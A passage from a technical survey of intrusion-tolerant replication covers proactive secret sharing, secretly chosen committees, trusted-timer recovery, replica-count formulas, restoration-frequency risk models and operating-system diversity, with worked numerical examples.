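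The attacker may also alter a stored share and leave. To detect this, every server keeps a commitment to every share, and before each renewal the servers compare these lists and go by the majority. Suppose server 3 has lost its share of 9. If servers 1 and 2 sent it their shares, it would learn the secret, so they first jointly add a random line that is zero at x = 3, for example 2x − 6. Their shares of 12 and 2 become 8 and 0, which they send to server 3. Server 3 extends the line through these two points to x = 3 and gets 9, its correct share. If it extends the line to x = 0, it gets 16 and learns nothing about the secret.

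### Moving a secret to new servers

A secret may outlive the servers that hold it. *Pivot* (2026), a scheme for keeping a long-lived cryptographic key, replaces servers by having the old ones split their shares again. In the formula for the secret, calculated modulo 17, server 1 contributes 2 × 12 = 24, which reduces to 7, and server 2 contributes −2, which is equivalent to 15. Each splits its contribution among the new servers, and each new server adds the pieces it receives. The new shares then recover 7 + 15 = 22, which reduces to 5, although nobody reassembled the secret during the handover. If server 2 splits 16 instead of 15, the secret becomes 6, even though the pieces server 2 sends are consistent with one another. *Pivot* therefore requires each old server to prove that the number it splits comes from its actual share.

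Herzberg and colleagues assume a common clock and a broadcast channel that reaches every server at once. An attacker who can delay messages can violate both assumptions. The renewal protocol in *APSS*, by Zhou, Schneider and Van Renesse, needs no timing limits, but its communication grows exponentially with the number of servers.

Recent schemes are far more efficient. *GoSSamer* (Xing, Liu and colleagues, 2025) moves secrets between changing groups of servers, called committees, on a network where messages can be delayed for any length of time. The two committees first create shares of the same random number, the mask, which nobody knows. The old committee adds the mask to the secret and reveals only the sum to the new committee, whose members each subtract their share of the mask from it. For example, if the secret is 5 and the mask is 9, the new committee sees 14. If its shares of the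 mask are 11, 13 and 15, subtracting them from 14 modulo 17 gives 3, 1 and 16, which are valid shares of 5.

Earlier designs used computationally heavy commitments, similar to the powers of g, to check that both committees held the same mask. Xing and colleagues instead have both committees compute the same random combination of their masked values and compare the results, which needs only hash functions and ordinary symmetric encryption. They also reduce the traffic between the committees, so that traffic per secret grows in proportion to the committee's size rather than its square.

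In their tests on Amazon servers in four regions, moving 30,000 secrets between committees of 31 members took 71.8 seconds, compared with 1,417.9 seconds for LongLive, a leading scheme from 2023. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) save communication differently in *Optimistic Asynchronous Dynamic-committee Proactive Secret Sharing*, with a faster procedure for when all servers are honest and the network is prompt. They measured delays of 1.9 to 8 seconds for committees of 4 to 64 members, but the basic version of their scheme relies on a trusted setup.

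In Xing and colleagues' scheme, periods don't follow a clock. A server leaves a period only after irreversibly erasing all its secrets from that period. An attacker can therefore lengthen a period by delaying the hand-over, and even then the security proof requires that he control fewer than a third of the committee throughout. The proof also assumes that he chooses his targets before the period begins, so it doesn't cover an attacker who can wait for the committee's names and then break into its members.

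### Choosing participants in secret

Algorand, a cryptocurrency whose users must agree on a common record of payments, addresses this problem by not announcing its committees. *Algorand* (Gilad, Hemo and colleagues, 2017) describes an agreement protocol in which a new committee votes at each step. Members need no private records from earlier steps, because anyone who has followed the published votes can work out what a correct member should send next. A completely different committee can therefore take over after any step, a property called player replaceability. Castro and Liskov's replicas lack this property because each must keep its own log.

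Users find out by private lottery whether they belong to a committee. A user's computer combines its secret key with a public random value and the step number to produce a random-looking number and a proof that it computed the number correctly. If the number falls below a limit, the user has a seat. The limit depends on how much money the user holds, so an attacker gains nothing by opening thousands of accounts. Nobody else can compute the result in advance, but anyone can check it once the user sends a vote with the proof attached.

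So the attacker learns who the members are only when they vote, and by then their work is done. He could still break into a member's computer afterwards, steal the signing key and sign a second, contradictory vote for the same step. Gilad and colleagues suggest that users prepare a series of keys in advance and destroy each one before sending the message it signed.

When a committee is drawn at random, it can also exceed its fault bound by chance. Suppose the attacker controls 20% of a very large pool. A committee of four tolerates one faulty member, but a random draw would include two or more about 18% of the time. A committee of 100 tolerates 33, and the chance of drawing 34 or more is below 0.1%. Secretly chosen committees therefore have to be much larger than the groups of four or seven replicas common in Byzantine fault tolerance.

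### You Only Speak Once

Algorand's committees have nothing secret to pass on, because all their votes are public. A committee that computes on private data, or holds shares of a key, has to pass its shares to successors whose identities nobody is supposed to know.

Gentry, Halevi and colleagues (2021) study this problem in *YOSO* ("You Only Speak Once") for secure multiparty computation, in which several parties compute a result from private inputs without revealing them. They write each protocol for roles rather than machines. A role receives the messages addressed to it, sends a single message and then ceases to exist. A separate mechanism assigns the roles to machines, and an attacker cannot tell which machine has a role until that machine sends its message. Gentry and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, the computation stays private and always delivers its result as long as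 most roles in every step are honest.

Their proofs take the assignment mechanism for granted. Benhamouda, Gentry and colleagues (2020) had described one in *Can a Public Blockchain Keep a Secret?* It works in four steps:

1. A private lottery selects a group of nominators.
2. Each nominator picks a machine at random and creates a new pair of keys for it. The nominator publishes the public key, together with the private key encrypted so that only the chosen machine can read it and nobody else can tell whom it is for.
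3. The current committee encrypts its shares with the published keys and posts them, without knowing who will receive them.
4. Every machine tries to decrypt the posted private keys. A machine that succeeds learns that it has a seat and collects its shares.

The nominators make this mechanism more vulnerable than a direct lottery. If the attacker controls a fraction p of the machines, he controls about the same fraction of the nominators, who can give all their seats to his machines. Honest nominators choose his machines by chance a fraction p of the time. He therefore ends up with

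p + (1 − p)p = 1 − (1 − p)²

of the seats. With a quarter of the machines he gets about 44% of them. To keep him below half, p must be less than 1 − √½, or about 29%.

Erasure matters even more here than in ordinary share renewal. Each member's single message reveals which machine had the seat, so the attacker soon knows every machine in the previous committee. If those machines still hold their shares or the private keys for their seats, the attacker can break into them later and recover the secret. Each machine must therefore prepare its message, erase everything secret and only then send the message. Konring (2023), in *On Large-Scale Multiparty Computation with sub-linear Communication using Ephemeral Servers*, compares this to programmed cell death, in which a cell breaks up its contents before destroying itself.

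Limiting each participant to one message adds a lot of overhead, and some designs relax the limit. *Rumors MPC* (2025) lets the members of a committee talk among themselves for a few rounds but gives them only one round to communicate with the next committee. Its version with perfect security needs five rounds per committee, during which the members are exposed to attack. Its communication also grows with the sixth power of the committee's size, so doubling the committee can multiply the traffic by 64.

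These are the closest formal results to the idea of protection through short-lived AI copies, and they attribute the protection to several conditions besides a short life:

- **The attacker cannot predict who will act.** If he knows which machine will hold a role, he can break into it beforehand, and it will be compromised for its entire short life.
- **A participant finishes before he can reach it.** Sending a single message meets this condition, because the message that exposes the machine also completes its work. With several rounds, a break-in has to take longer than the remaining rounds.
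- **Participants erase their secrets before they become visible.** Otherwise the attacker can collect the secrets later from machines that no longer have any role.
- **Each committee has enough honest members.** This requires large random committees and a mostly honest pool. A common flaw can defeat it, because drawing new members doesn't help if the attacker can compromise most of the pool.
- **Successors can check what they receive.** A participant that disappears after passing on a false value leaves the error behind, as server 2 did when it split 16 instead of 15.

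## Why recovery needs a trusted clock and spare replicas

Restored replicas and participants who speak only once are both safe because they finish before the attacker can reach enough of them. This protection requires a limit on how long they take. Sousa, Neves and Veríssimo (2005), in *How Resilient are Distributed f Fault/Intrusion-Tolerant Systems?*, objected that several recovery schemes had no such limit. The schemes' designers had assumed an asynchronous system, in which an attacker can delay any message or computation, including the recovery itself, for as long as he likes.

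### Exhaustion-safety

The exhaustion time of a replicated service is how long the attacker needs, counted from the start of the run, to make f + 1 replicas faulty at once. The execution time is how long the run lasts. A system is exhaustion-safe if, in every possible execution,

execution time < exhaustion time.

Nobody can guarantee that a system failing this test will run correctly for its whole life, though it may if the attacker is slow or never comes.

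*On the Resilience of Intrusion-Tolerant Distributed Systems* (Sousa, Neves and colleagues, 2006) proves that an asynchronous system cannot be exhaustion-safe if its exhaustion time has an upper limit. Suppose an attacker can always take f + 1 replicas within a year. An asynchronous system has no upper limit on its execution time, so at least one possible execution lasts longer than a year, and the attacker exceeds the fault bound before it finishes. The same reasoning applies to a synchronous service meant to run indefinitely.

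Proactive recovery requires only that the gap between recoveries be shorter than the year the attacker needs to compromise f + 1 replicas. If the recovery procedure is itself asynchronous, nothing limits that gap, because the attacker can delay the signal that starts a recovery, or the messages it needs, until he has compromised that many.

The proof follows mostly from its definitions, and its practical importance depends on what causes the faults. Hardware failures and ordinary bugs occur more or less at random, so designers can estimate how often they will happen and how long a run will take, then add enough replicas to make exhaustion as unlikely as they wish. Sousa and his co-authors accept that asynchronous systems have worked well for years on this basis. But an attacker can cause the execution that the designers considered too unlikely to matter.

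### The attack on CODEX

CODEX (Cornell Data Exchange) stores secrets and gives them to authorised clients. It runs on at least 3f + 1 servers. These hold shares of the private key that decrypts the secrets, and any f + 1 shares are enough to recover the key. The servers renew their shares with APSS, the protocol that needs no timing limits. CODEX's designers wrote that renewals could be as little as a few minutes apart.

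Sousa (2007), in *Proactive Resilience*, his doctoral thesis, describes an attack that never breaks CODEX's assumptions. With four servers, A, B, C and D, two shares recover the key, and the attack goes as follows:

1. The attacker breaks into A, slows its clock and leaves. He then does the same to B. He takes no shares and never controls more than one server at a time.
2. He cuts the links between these two servers and the others. This is necessary because a server starts a renewal when its own timer runs out or when another server tells it to.
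3. He breaks into A again and reads its share, and then does the same to B. Neither server has renewed its share in the meantime, so the two shares fit together and give him the key.
4. He restores the links.

If the clocks ran a thousand times too slowly, a renewal due in ten minutes would be almost a week away. An attacker with the key can decrypt the secrets on the servers he visited and any that clients submit later.

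An asynchronous model allows clocks to run at any rate and messages to arrive arbitrarily late. A and B therefore count as correct servers as soon as the attacker leaves, even though their clocks are still slow. CODEX needed clocks that kept roughly to real time, but its designers chose a model that does not guarantee them. Sousa inspected CODEX's code to confirm how renewals start.

He argues that COCA, the predecessor of CODEX, has the same weakness, although it also restores the servers' code and data. COCA allows at most f compromised servers in each window of vulnerability, but it defines the window by the start and end of recoveries, so an attacker who delays recoveries lengthens the window. A recovery would correct a slowed clock only if the clock is part of the state that COCA restores, and its designers do not mention clocks.

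The formal model of asynchronous share renewal that Cachin and colleagues published in 2002 has a similar gap. Each server in the model counts time by sending itself messages over the network, which the attacker can delay. When they discuss how to build such a system, they let an external clock start each period and assume an intruder cannot influence it. In Sousa's view, this conflicts with their claim that the system is asynchronous.

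### What Castro and Liskov already accepted

Sousa acknowledges that the CODEX attack does not work on Castro and Liskov's system, because a hardware watchdog starts each recovery. Castro and Liskov acknowledge that their limit on faults per window is a timing assumption, and their replicas monitor for slow recoveries and alert an administrator.

Sousa replies that the watchdog guarantees only that a recovery starts. The rest runs as an ordinary program and depends on a network that the attacker can slow down, so a recovery might never finish, and the window could last as long as the service. He adds that an attacker who can alter clocks might prevent the other replicas from noticing the delay. Castro and Liskov also do not explain what protects the connection between the watchdog and the program it starts.

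Castro and Liskov agree with Sousa that nobody can guarantee the length of the window on a fully asynchronous network, but they disagree about where to put the timing assumption. Castro and Liskov add trusted hardware to an asynchronous protocol and leave the administrator to deal with long delays. Sousa wants the assumption in the system model, so that designers have to say which component meets it and how.

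It is also unclear whether an alarm is enough. It doesn't help a service that has to run unattended, and it may fail if replicas time recoveries with clocks the attacker can slow. But a replica could in principle check recovery times against its watchdog timer, so hidden delays seem fixable within Castro and Liskov's design. Delays the attacker doesn't hide are harder to deal with, because somebody still has to intervene.

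### A small component that keeps time

Sousa's remedy divides each machine into two parts. The larger part runs the operating system and the service, and it may be asynchronous and open to attack. The smaller part is a trusted component he calls a wormhole. It has a reliable clock and known limits on its processing time, and he assumes it can fail only by crashing. It could be a tamper-resistant circuit board or a protected layer of software. If the trusted components need to exchange messages to carry out a recovery, they use a private network.

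When a replica's turn comes, its trusted component shuts down the operating system, restores any altered code from a read-only copy and restarts the machine. It can load a different version of the operating system each time, so an attack that worked before the recovery may not work afterwards. All these steps take place on one machine, so the designers can add up the longest time each step can take to get an upper limit, TD, on the time for the whole recovery.

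Write TP for the longest time between the starts of two successive recoveries of the same replica. Sousa and colleagues prove that the system is exhaustion-safe if

TP + TD < the shortest time in which the attacker can make f + 1 replicas faulty.

The full condition has another term on the left for recoveries that several machines carry out together, because the machines may start at slightly different moments.

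The proof resembles Castro and Liskov's derivation of the window of vulnerability, with TP + TD as the longest time a replica can stay faulty.

The proof assumes that however many replicas the attacker already holds, he needs just as long to take another f + 1. It also does not account for an attacker who learns from one break-in how to carry out the next faster. Sousa does not claim to solve the problem of an attacker stronger than the designers assumed. He recommends making the replicas different, for example by varying their software.

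Sousa showed that timely recovery is feasible for a small task. His prototype used the trusted components to renew shares of a secret on up to six 500 MHz computers, with a real-time operating system and a separate network. In 65,535 renewals for each configuration, none took longer than 27.4 milliseconds. He calculated that renewing the shares every 1.9 seconds would stop an attacker who needs two shares and can steal one per second, while using only 1.6% of the running time. However, the measurements don't prove an upper limit on renewal time, and rebooting a machine takes far longer than renewing a share.

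A trusted clock also can't guarantee that a restored replica gets its data back. If an attacker has corrupted the data, the replica must fetch correct data from the others over the ordinary network, where the attacker can delay the transfer. Sousa accepts that the transfer could take any length of time. He suggests that designers choose a TD long enough for transfers under normal conditions and have the trusted component warn an administrator when one takes too long. He also argues that an attack that blocks transfers would probably have made the service unreachable for its clients anyway. Castro and Liskov gave a similar answer.

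The two designs also differ in what they count as a correct replica. Sousa counts a replica as correct once it runs clean code, whereas Castro and Liskov also require its data to be correct. A replica with clean code can refuse to answer until it has its data, so a delayed transfer need not cause wrong answers. But an attacker who blocks every transfer could still cause the failure that Castro and Liskov pointed out, in which too many replicas lose their data before recovery finishes.

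### Why four replicas become six

In Castro and Liskov's system, a recovering replica keeps serving except while it reboots. If one of four replicas is compromised and stays silent, the service can therefore halt while another reboots.

Sousa calculates how many replicas would prevent this. Write k for the largest number of replicas that recover at the same time. In the worst case, f replicas are compromised and silent while another k are recovering, so the service has to proceed with answers from n − f − k. Any two groups of that size have at least 2(n − f − k) − n members in common. At least f + 1 members must be in both groups, so that one of them is correct:

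2(n − f − k) − n ≥ f + 1, and therefore n ≥ 3f + 2k + 1.

The service needs three more replicas for each compromised replica it has to tolerate, but only two more for each recovering replica, because a recovering replica is unavailable and sends no false messages.

For f = 1 and k = 1, the service needs six replicas and certificates of four. Any two groups of four drawn from six share at least two members, and at most one of those is compromised. Five replicas would not be enough, because the service would have to proceed with groups of three, and two such groups might share only the compromised replica.

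Sousa simulated 10,000 seconds of operation with four replicas and with six. Each replica recovered once every 260 seconds, and each recovery took 43 seconds, the time Castro and Liskov had measured. A simulated attacker took over random replicas at fixed intervals. Without attacks, an average request took about 50 milliseconds. With six replicas, it stayed close to that regardless of the attack rate, but with four it rose to more than three seconds when the attacker took over replicas almost as fast as they recovered, because requests had to wait whenever one replica was compromised and another was recovering.

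The formula applies to services whose replicas must agree on the order of requests. A firewall that checks each message separately needs only 2f + k + 1 replicas, or four for f = k = 1.

### How long a full cycle takes

The replicas recover in groups of k, one group after another. There are n/k groups, rounded up, and each may take up to TD. One full cycle therefore takes

TP ≥ ⌈n/k⌉ × TD,

where the brackets mean rounding up. If six replicas recover one at a time and each needs two and a half minutes, a cycle lasts 6 × 2.5 = 15 minutes. Since TP + TD is then 17.5 minutes, the guarantee holds only if the attacker needs longer than that to take two replicas.

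### Recovering a replica that misbehaves

Fifteen minutes is a long time to leave a compromised replica flooding the network. *Resilient Intrusion Tolerance through Proactive and Reactive Recovery*, by Sousa, Bessani and colleagues, therefore lets the other replicas request an earlier recovery. A replica can tell the trusted components that it suspects another, for instance when an expected message has not arrived. It can also report a detection if it has conclusive evidence of a fault, such as a message with an invalid signature.

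The response depends on how many different replicas have reported the same machine:

- **With f + 1 detections, recovery begins at once.** At least one of the reports comes from a correct replica, so the machine really is faulty. It already counts as one of the f faulty replicas, and taking it offline leaves no fewer correct replicas than before.
- **With f + 1 reports but fewer than f + 1 detections, the machine waits for a reserved slot.** It may be healthy but overloaded, and restarting it at the wrong moment could leave too few correct replicas to continue.
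- **With fewer than f + 1 reports, nothing happens.** Otherwise the compromised replicas could have healthy ones restarted whenever they liked.

Compromised replicas can still cause a healthy replica to be restarted by adding false reports to a correct replica's mistaken suspicion. When f = 1, one false report and one mistaken suspicion are enough. The reserved slots keep these restarts from stopping the service, because they ensure that no more than k correct replicas are recovering at once.

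The schedule sets aside ⌈f/k⌉ reserved slots before each scheduled recovery, enough to recover f suspected replicas. The trusted components assign the slots in the same order on every machine. If a suspected replica's scheduled recovery would come before the next free slot, it simply waits for that recovery. Sousa and colleagues give the length of the full cycle as

TP = ⌈n/k⌉ × (⌈f/k⌉ + 1) × TD.

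For f = k = 1, each recovery of two and a half minutes now has a reserved slot of the same length before it, so the cycle takes 6 × 2 × 2.5 = 30 minutes. A suspected replica waits no more than about five minutes for the next reserved slot, if no other replica has taken it. But an intruder who does nothing suspicious can keep a replica for up to twice as long as without reserved slots.

Operators can shorten the cycle by recovering more replicas at once, but they then need more machines. The following figures assume f = 1 and recoveries of two and a half minutes:

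| Replicas recovering at once (k) | Replicas needed | Groups | Cycle | Cycle with reserved slots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 15 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 10 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 3 | 10 | 4 | 10 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 4 | 12 | 3 | 7.5 minutes | 15 minutes |

Adding two replicas shortens the cycle by a third, but adding another two has no effect because the number of groups stays at four. There are always at least three groups, whatever the value of k, because n is more than twice k.

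### When the trusted hardware has to recover

Sousa's design keeps the trusted component running while it restores the rest of the machine. *Not eXactly Byzantine* (Leinweber and Hartenstein, 2025) examines what happens when the trusted part itself crashes and loses its memory. Its replication system, NxBFT, relies on trusted execution environments, protected areas of a processor whose code and data the rest of the machine can't read or change. The protected program in each replica, called an enclave, signs every message with a secret key and numbers it with a counter that only goes up. The other replicas accept only one message for each number, so a replica can't send message 7 as a deposit to one replica and as a withdrawal to another. This lets NxBFT work with 2f + 1 replicas instead of 3f + 1.

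A crash erases a replica's key and counter. The replica restarts with a new key and a counter at zero, and the others must agree on which of its earlier messages to accept. Suppose the replicas are A, B and C, and C crashes just after sending a message that reaches B but not A. A and B agree to accept C's new key. When the old message reaches A, A rejects it because C signed it with the old key. B has already accepted it, so A and B may order the requests differently.

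A majority vote cannot resolve this. B may be the only correct replica that has received the message, and a majority could form without B. B would then have to undo something it had already accepted, which the protocol does not allow. Leinweber and Hartenstein conclude that every replica must take part in the recovery. In their procedure, each one reports which of C's messages it has, and the replicas adopt the longest valid sequence. Delays can't cause a wrong result, but the recovery finishes only if all replicas respond and the network delivers their messages in time.

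They consider this acceptable because they expect the service to be run jointly by regulated organisations that can arrange periods of prompt communication. They also assume that operators do not attack their own trusted hardware. Their procedure deals with crashes, but using it for proactive recovery would be risky. If operators reset the enclaves at every scheduled recovery, an attacker who controlled a single replica could stay silent and block all the others from recovering.

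### Repairing the data at every step

Some faults corrupt a machine's data but leave its program intact. *Self-Stabilizing Replicated State Machine Coping with Byzantine and Recurring Transient Faults* (Dolev, Hendin and colleagues, 2025) describes a protocol that continually repairs such damage. The machines agree on the current state of the service before each step, and every correct machine computes the next state from the agreed version, even if its own data differed. A machine with corrupted data therefore returns to the correct state without waiting for a scheduled recovery. The protocol is also self-stabilising, meaning it returns to correct operation from any starting state, however corrupted.

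Dolev and his co-authors state that the protocol tolerates up to ⌈n/3⌉ − 1 Byzantine machines and, in each round of agreement, up to ⌈n/6⌉ − 1 others whose data an attacker has corrupted. With 18 machines, the protocol tolerates five Byzantine machines and two more with corrupted data per round. It can tolerate more corrupted machines if the corruption is random.

These results depend on stronger timing assumptions than any of the earlier designs. They assume that a common pulse from an external timing mechanism starts each round on all the machines at once, and that every message arrives before the next pulse. The protocol can't remove an intruder who has changed a machine's program. That machine counts as one of the five Byzantine machines until the operators restore its code by some other means.

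## Probability models: how often to restore, and what a common flaw does

Trusted timers and spare replicas let operators keep to a recovery schedule, but they don't determine how often to restore replicas. Restoring more often gives an attacker less time to gain control of f + 1 replicas at once. A short calculation shows how much this helps when the attacker has to break into each replica separately, but most of the benefit disappears if one attack works on every replica.

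### The gain from a shorter window

Suppose the attacker compromises each replica at an average rate λ, and success against one replica makes success against another no more likely. The operators restore all n replicas at the end of every window of length W. If W is short, the attacker takes a particular replica within one window with probability of about λW, and a particular group of f + 1 replicas with probability (λW)ᶠ⁺¹. Write C(n, f + 1) for the number of such groups. A service that runs for a time L passes through L/W windows, so the chance that the attacker exceeds the fault bound at least once is about

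(L/W) × C(n, f + 1) × (λW)ᶠ⁺¹ = L × C(n, f + 1) × λᶠ⁺¹ × Wᶠ.

The approximation holds while the result is small. Because of the last factor, halving W halves the risk when f = 1 and cuts it to a quarter when f = 2.

Take four replicas with f = 1, each with a 5% chance of compromise per month, and run the service for two years. Without recovery, a replica is still clean after 24 months with probability 0.95²⁴, or 29%. The service is within its limit only if at most one of the four has been compromised:

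0.292⁴ + 4 × 0.708 × 0.292³ = 0.078.

The attacker therefore exceeds the limit with a probability of about 92%. If the operators restore the replicas every month, he must take two within the same month. The chance of that is 1.4% per month, which adds up to 29% over two years. With thirty restorations a month, the risk falls to about 1.3%. The approximate formula gives the same result, since a 5% monthly chance corresponds to λ = 0.0513:

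24 × 6 × 0.0513² × (1/30) = 0.013.

The same calculation for seven replicas with f = 2 gives the right-hand column:

| Restoration | Risk over two years, four replicas | Risk over two years, seven replicas |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 92% | 97% |
| Monthly | 29% | 8.6% |
| Thirty times a month | 1.3% | 0.013% |

Without recovery, the three additional replicas make failure more likely, because the attacker compromises about five of the seven machines on average and the service can tolerate only two. Extra replicas help once the windows are short enough that a break-in is rare in any one window.

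These figures assume that the operators restore every replica at the same moment, instantly and perfectly. Real systems restore replicas in turn to keep the service running. Restoring in turn barely changes the risk in the four-replica example, because two replicas are compromised at the same time about as often either way. The time each recovery takes matters more, since it limits how short the window can be.

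*Proactive Service Migration for Long-Running Byzantine Fault Tolerant Systems* (Zhao, 2008) removes the reboot from that time by moving the service to standby machines that a trusted manager has already cleaned. The machines it leaves are then cleaned, with time for more thorough repairs, such as replacing the hard drive, because a reboot alone may not repair a compromised machine. But the scheme needs a large enough pool of spare machines, and Zhao assumes that attacks on standby machines succeed much less often than attacks on active ones.

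### When one attack works on every replica

The calculation multiplied the chance of one break-in by the chance of another, which is valid only if the break-ins are independent. Replicas that run the same software have the same flaws, so an attack that works on one will probably work on the rest.

Let γ be the rate at which the attacker finds an attack that works on every replica and takes less than W to carry out. If the service runs for a time L, the chance that the attacker finds at least one such attack is about γL when γL is small. W does not appear in this expression, so more frequent restoration does not reduce the risk.

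Even a small γ can add more risk than independent break-ins do. Suppose the chance of such a discovery is 1% per month. With four replicas and thirty restorations a month, the two-year risk rises from 1.3% to 22%. Restoring the replicas every hour would remove nearly all of the 1.3% that comes from independent break-ins, but the total risk would still be about 21%. If the chance of discovery were only 0.1% per month, the common attack would still add 2.4 percentage points, about twice the risk from independent break-ins.

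Garcia, Bessani and Neves (2011) point out in *Diverse OS Rejuvenation for Intrusion Tolerance* that the attacker keeps what he learned from the first break-in and can quickly take the system over again. The window between restorations therefore has to be shorter than the time he needs to repeat the attack, however long the first one took.

Castro and Liskov acknowledge that if the replicas' failures are strongly correlated, the chance of exceeding the fault bound may be no lower than the chance of a single fault. Four identical replicas could then be no safer than one machine. They add that recovery still helps against bugs whose effects build up as a program runs, such as a failure to release memory, and against occasional bugs and attacks that take longer than the window.

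For other attacks, Castro and Liskov recommend making the replicas different. Separate administrators and locations protect against one person's mistake or a physical intrusion. Different operating systems and independently written versions of the service protect against software flaws, provided the versions do not share those flaws.

### What vulnerability records show

Garcia, Bessani and colleagues (2011), in *OS Diversity for Intrusion Tolerance*, examined how often different operating systems share flaws. They used reports on 11 operating systems from the US National Vulnerability Database, a public catalogue of security flaws, covering 1994 to September 2010. After removing disputed and poorly specified entries, they sorted the remaining 1,887 flaws by hand according to the part of the system affected.

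The study counted the flaws that each pair of operating systems had in common, first for a server with many applications installed and then for a stripped-down one. The stripped-down server runs only the service itself and is physically protected, so only remotely exploitable flaws in the operating system count. This change reduced the number of shared flaws by 56% on average, and more than half of the 55 pairs then had at most one flaw in common.

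| Pair | All shared flaws | Shared flaws on a stripped-down server |
|---|---|---|
| Windows 2000 and Windows 2003 | 253 | 81 |
| OpenBSD and FreeBSD | 53 | 32 |
| Debian and Red Hat | 61 | 11 |
| Solaris and Debian | 4 | 2 |
| OpenBSD and Windows 2003 | 2 | 2 |
| Debian and Windows 2003 | 0 | 0 |

Systems from the same family share many flaws because they reuse one another's code. Between families, the numbers are small.

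Garcia and colleagues tested whether past records help in choosing replicas by selecting systems using the reports up to 2005 and checking the choice against reports from 2006 to 2010. For four identical replicas, the best choice was Debian, which had the fewest flaws in the earlier period. In the later period it had nine, any of which would have affected all four replicas. A set of Windows 2003, Solaris, Debian and OpenBSD had only one shared flaw, which affected OpenBSD and Windows 2003. That is a large improvement, but this one flaw could still defeat a service with f = 1, because it would compromise two of the four replicas.

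Garcia and colleagues suggest that organisations with tight budgets use two Linux and two BSD systems, which would be easier for one team to manage. However, they also counted seven remotely exploitable flaws shared by OpenBSD and NetBSD in the later period.

Some flaws were shared across all the families. Two affected six of the systems because they had similar implementations of the protocols that look up Internet names and assign network addresses. Another, which let attackers disrupt a machine's service, affected nine systems because it came from the design of TCP, the protocol that carries most Internet traffic. Programming teams that work independently still have to follow the same standards, so they can't avoid flaws in them.

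Operators can also lack enough different operating systems for all their replicas. Tolerating four compromised replicas takes 13 machines, so Garcia and colleagues looked at whether different releases of one operating system could count as different systems. Among three releases each of Debian and Red Hat, 11 of the 15 pairs shared no recorded flaw. They call this result preliminary, and it may be too favourable, because the database sometimes omits obsolete releases from the list of affected products.

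The records also have more general problems. A report may list several systems without making clear whether anyone confirmed the flaw in each. Researchers examine obscure software less closely than popular software, so some shared flaws never enter the database. Above all, the reports don't show how often attackers exploited the flaws. For these reasons, Garcia and colleagues describe their results as promising but not definitive.

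Choosing a good set of replicas once is not enough, because new flaws keep appearing. *Lazarus* (Garcia, Bessani and Neves, 2019) automates the management of diverse replicas. It follows public security reports, estimates the risk that the running replicas share a weakness, and replaces a replica when that risk rises.

Such a system depends on analysts rating new flaws promptly, but they can fall behind. Of the 3,370 reports that the US database received in March 2024, its analysts had processed only 199. *HAL 9000* (2023), a risk manager for intrusion-tolerant systems, uses machine learning to predict severity scores for unrated flaws.

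### New code at every restoration

Using different operating systems forces the attacker to develop several attacks. *DIVERSYS*, a related proposal, starts from the observation that f + 1 different replicas will eventually be compromised if the attacker has enough time. He could spend one year on an attack against Debian and another on one against Solaris, then use both in an afternoon. Scheduled recovery of the same systems doesn't prevent this, so *DIVERSYS* replaces a recovering replica with a different one. An attack prepared earlier may then no longer have a target.

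There are too few operating systems to provide a steady supply of new replicas. In *Proactive Obfuscation* (2010), Roeder and Schneider generate replicas automatically by transforming a program's code without changing what the program does. Their method periodically restarts each server with a newly transformed version. They built two prototypes, a distributed firewall and a distributed storage service.

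Many attacks depend on details that such a transformation changes. For example, an attacker may exploit a memory error to make a program jump to a fragment of its own code that is useful to him. He has to know where in memory that fragment is. If the compiler has put it somewhere else, the same attack usually crashes the program instead of giving him control. The flaw remains, so an attacker who can crash enough replicas at once can still halt the service, but he no longer controls its answers.

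Castro and Liskov had suggested this combination earlier. They considered randomised code fairly weak by itself but potentially very effective with proactive recovery, because the attacker has only a limited time to work out each version. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are 65,536 possible layouts and the attacker can test ten a second on each of four replicas. If the layouts never change, he compromises two replicas in about 44 minutes on average. If every replica gets a new layout every four minutes, he can test 2,400 layouts per replica in each window, which gives him a 3.7% chance of compromising any one replica. He needs to compromise two in the same window, and the chance of that is about 0.8%, so he now takes almost nine hours on average.

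Nine hours is still far too short for a real service, but the benefit grows quickly with the number of layouts. With about four billion layouts, the average time rises from about five years without new layouts to about four million years with them. This assumes that the attacker can only guess the layout, but a second flaw that reveals the contents of memory could let the attacker read it directly.

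Some flaws remain however many times a program is recompiled. In an SQL injection, an attacker enters database commands where the program expects ordinary text, and the program passes them to the database. Every transformed version does the same, because the transformation preserves the program's behaviour, including this flaw.

Frequent changes can also reduce throughput. *n-m-Variant Systems* (2019) combines diverse web servers with regular restoration. Refreshing half the servers used for each request reduced throughput by 65% in a configuration estimated to resist attack for 108 seconds. A configuration estimated to resist attack for 12 days reduced it by 83%. Both figures assume that 10% of the traffic is malicious.

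Writing a program differently, rather than only compiling it differently, might avoid some flaws in its logic. Garcia and colleagues cite a survey by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, which found that using several independently developed programs makes a system more reliable, even though their failures are not completely independent. Writing several versions by hand is costly, and *PatchyBFT* (2026) proposes using large language models to diversify fault-tolerant systems automatically. The benefit would depend on whether the model makes the same mistakes in every version.

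### A model of thirty years

Operators of power grids or banking systems need to know whether a service will stay correct for decades. Platania, Obenshain and colleagues (2014), in *Towards a Practical Survivable Intrusion Tolerant Replication System*, calculate this for a system that restores one replica at a time and gives it newly randomised code. For each version, a compiler uses a new 64-bit random seed to insert instructions that do nothing, replace others with equivalent ones and rearrange how the program uses memory.

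Their model has four inputs: the number of replicas n, the life of the system in years y, the number of restorations per day across the whole system r, and the strength of a replica c. Strength is the probability that a replica would remain uncompromised for a year without restoration. The probability that it remains uncompromised for one period between restorations is

p = c^(1/(365r)).

At the end of any period, the most recently restored replica has been exposed for one period, the one before it for two, and so on up to n. They are still correct with probabilities p, p², and so on up to pⁿ. From these, Platania and colleagues calculate the probability S that no more than f replicas are compromised. The system survives its whole life with probability

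S^(365 × r × y).

The size of the service's data limits r. In tests with seven replicas, checking and transferring a terabyte took 8 hours and 41 minutes, so the operators could restore at most two replicas a day. A gigabyte took about half a minute.

Platania and colleagues report that seven replicas holding a terabyte, with one restored each day, need a strength of 0.54 for a 95% chance of lasting 30 years. This is almost exactly the strength of the replicas in the earlier example, because 0.95¹² = 0.54. Their published formula gives a less favourable answer, however. With a strength of 0.54 it yields a survival probability of about 90%, and reaching 95% takes a strength of about 0.61. The simpler formula for the risk of exceeding the bound also points to 90% or so. Each replica is restored once a week, or every 0.23 months, which gives

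360 × 35 × 0.0513³ × 0.23² = 0.09.

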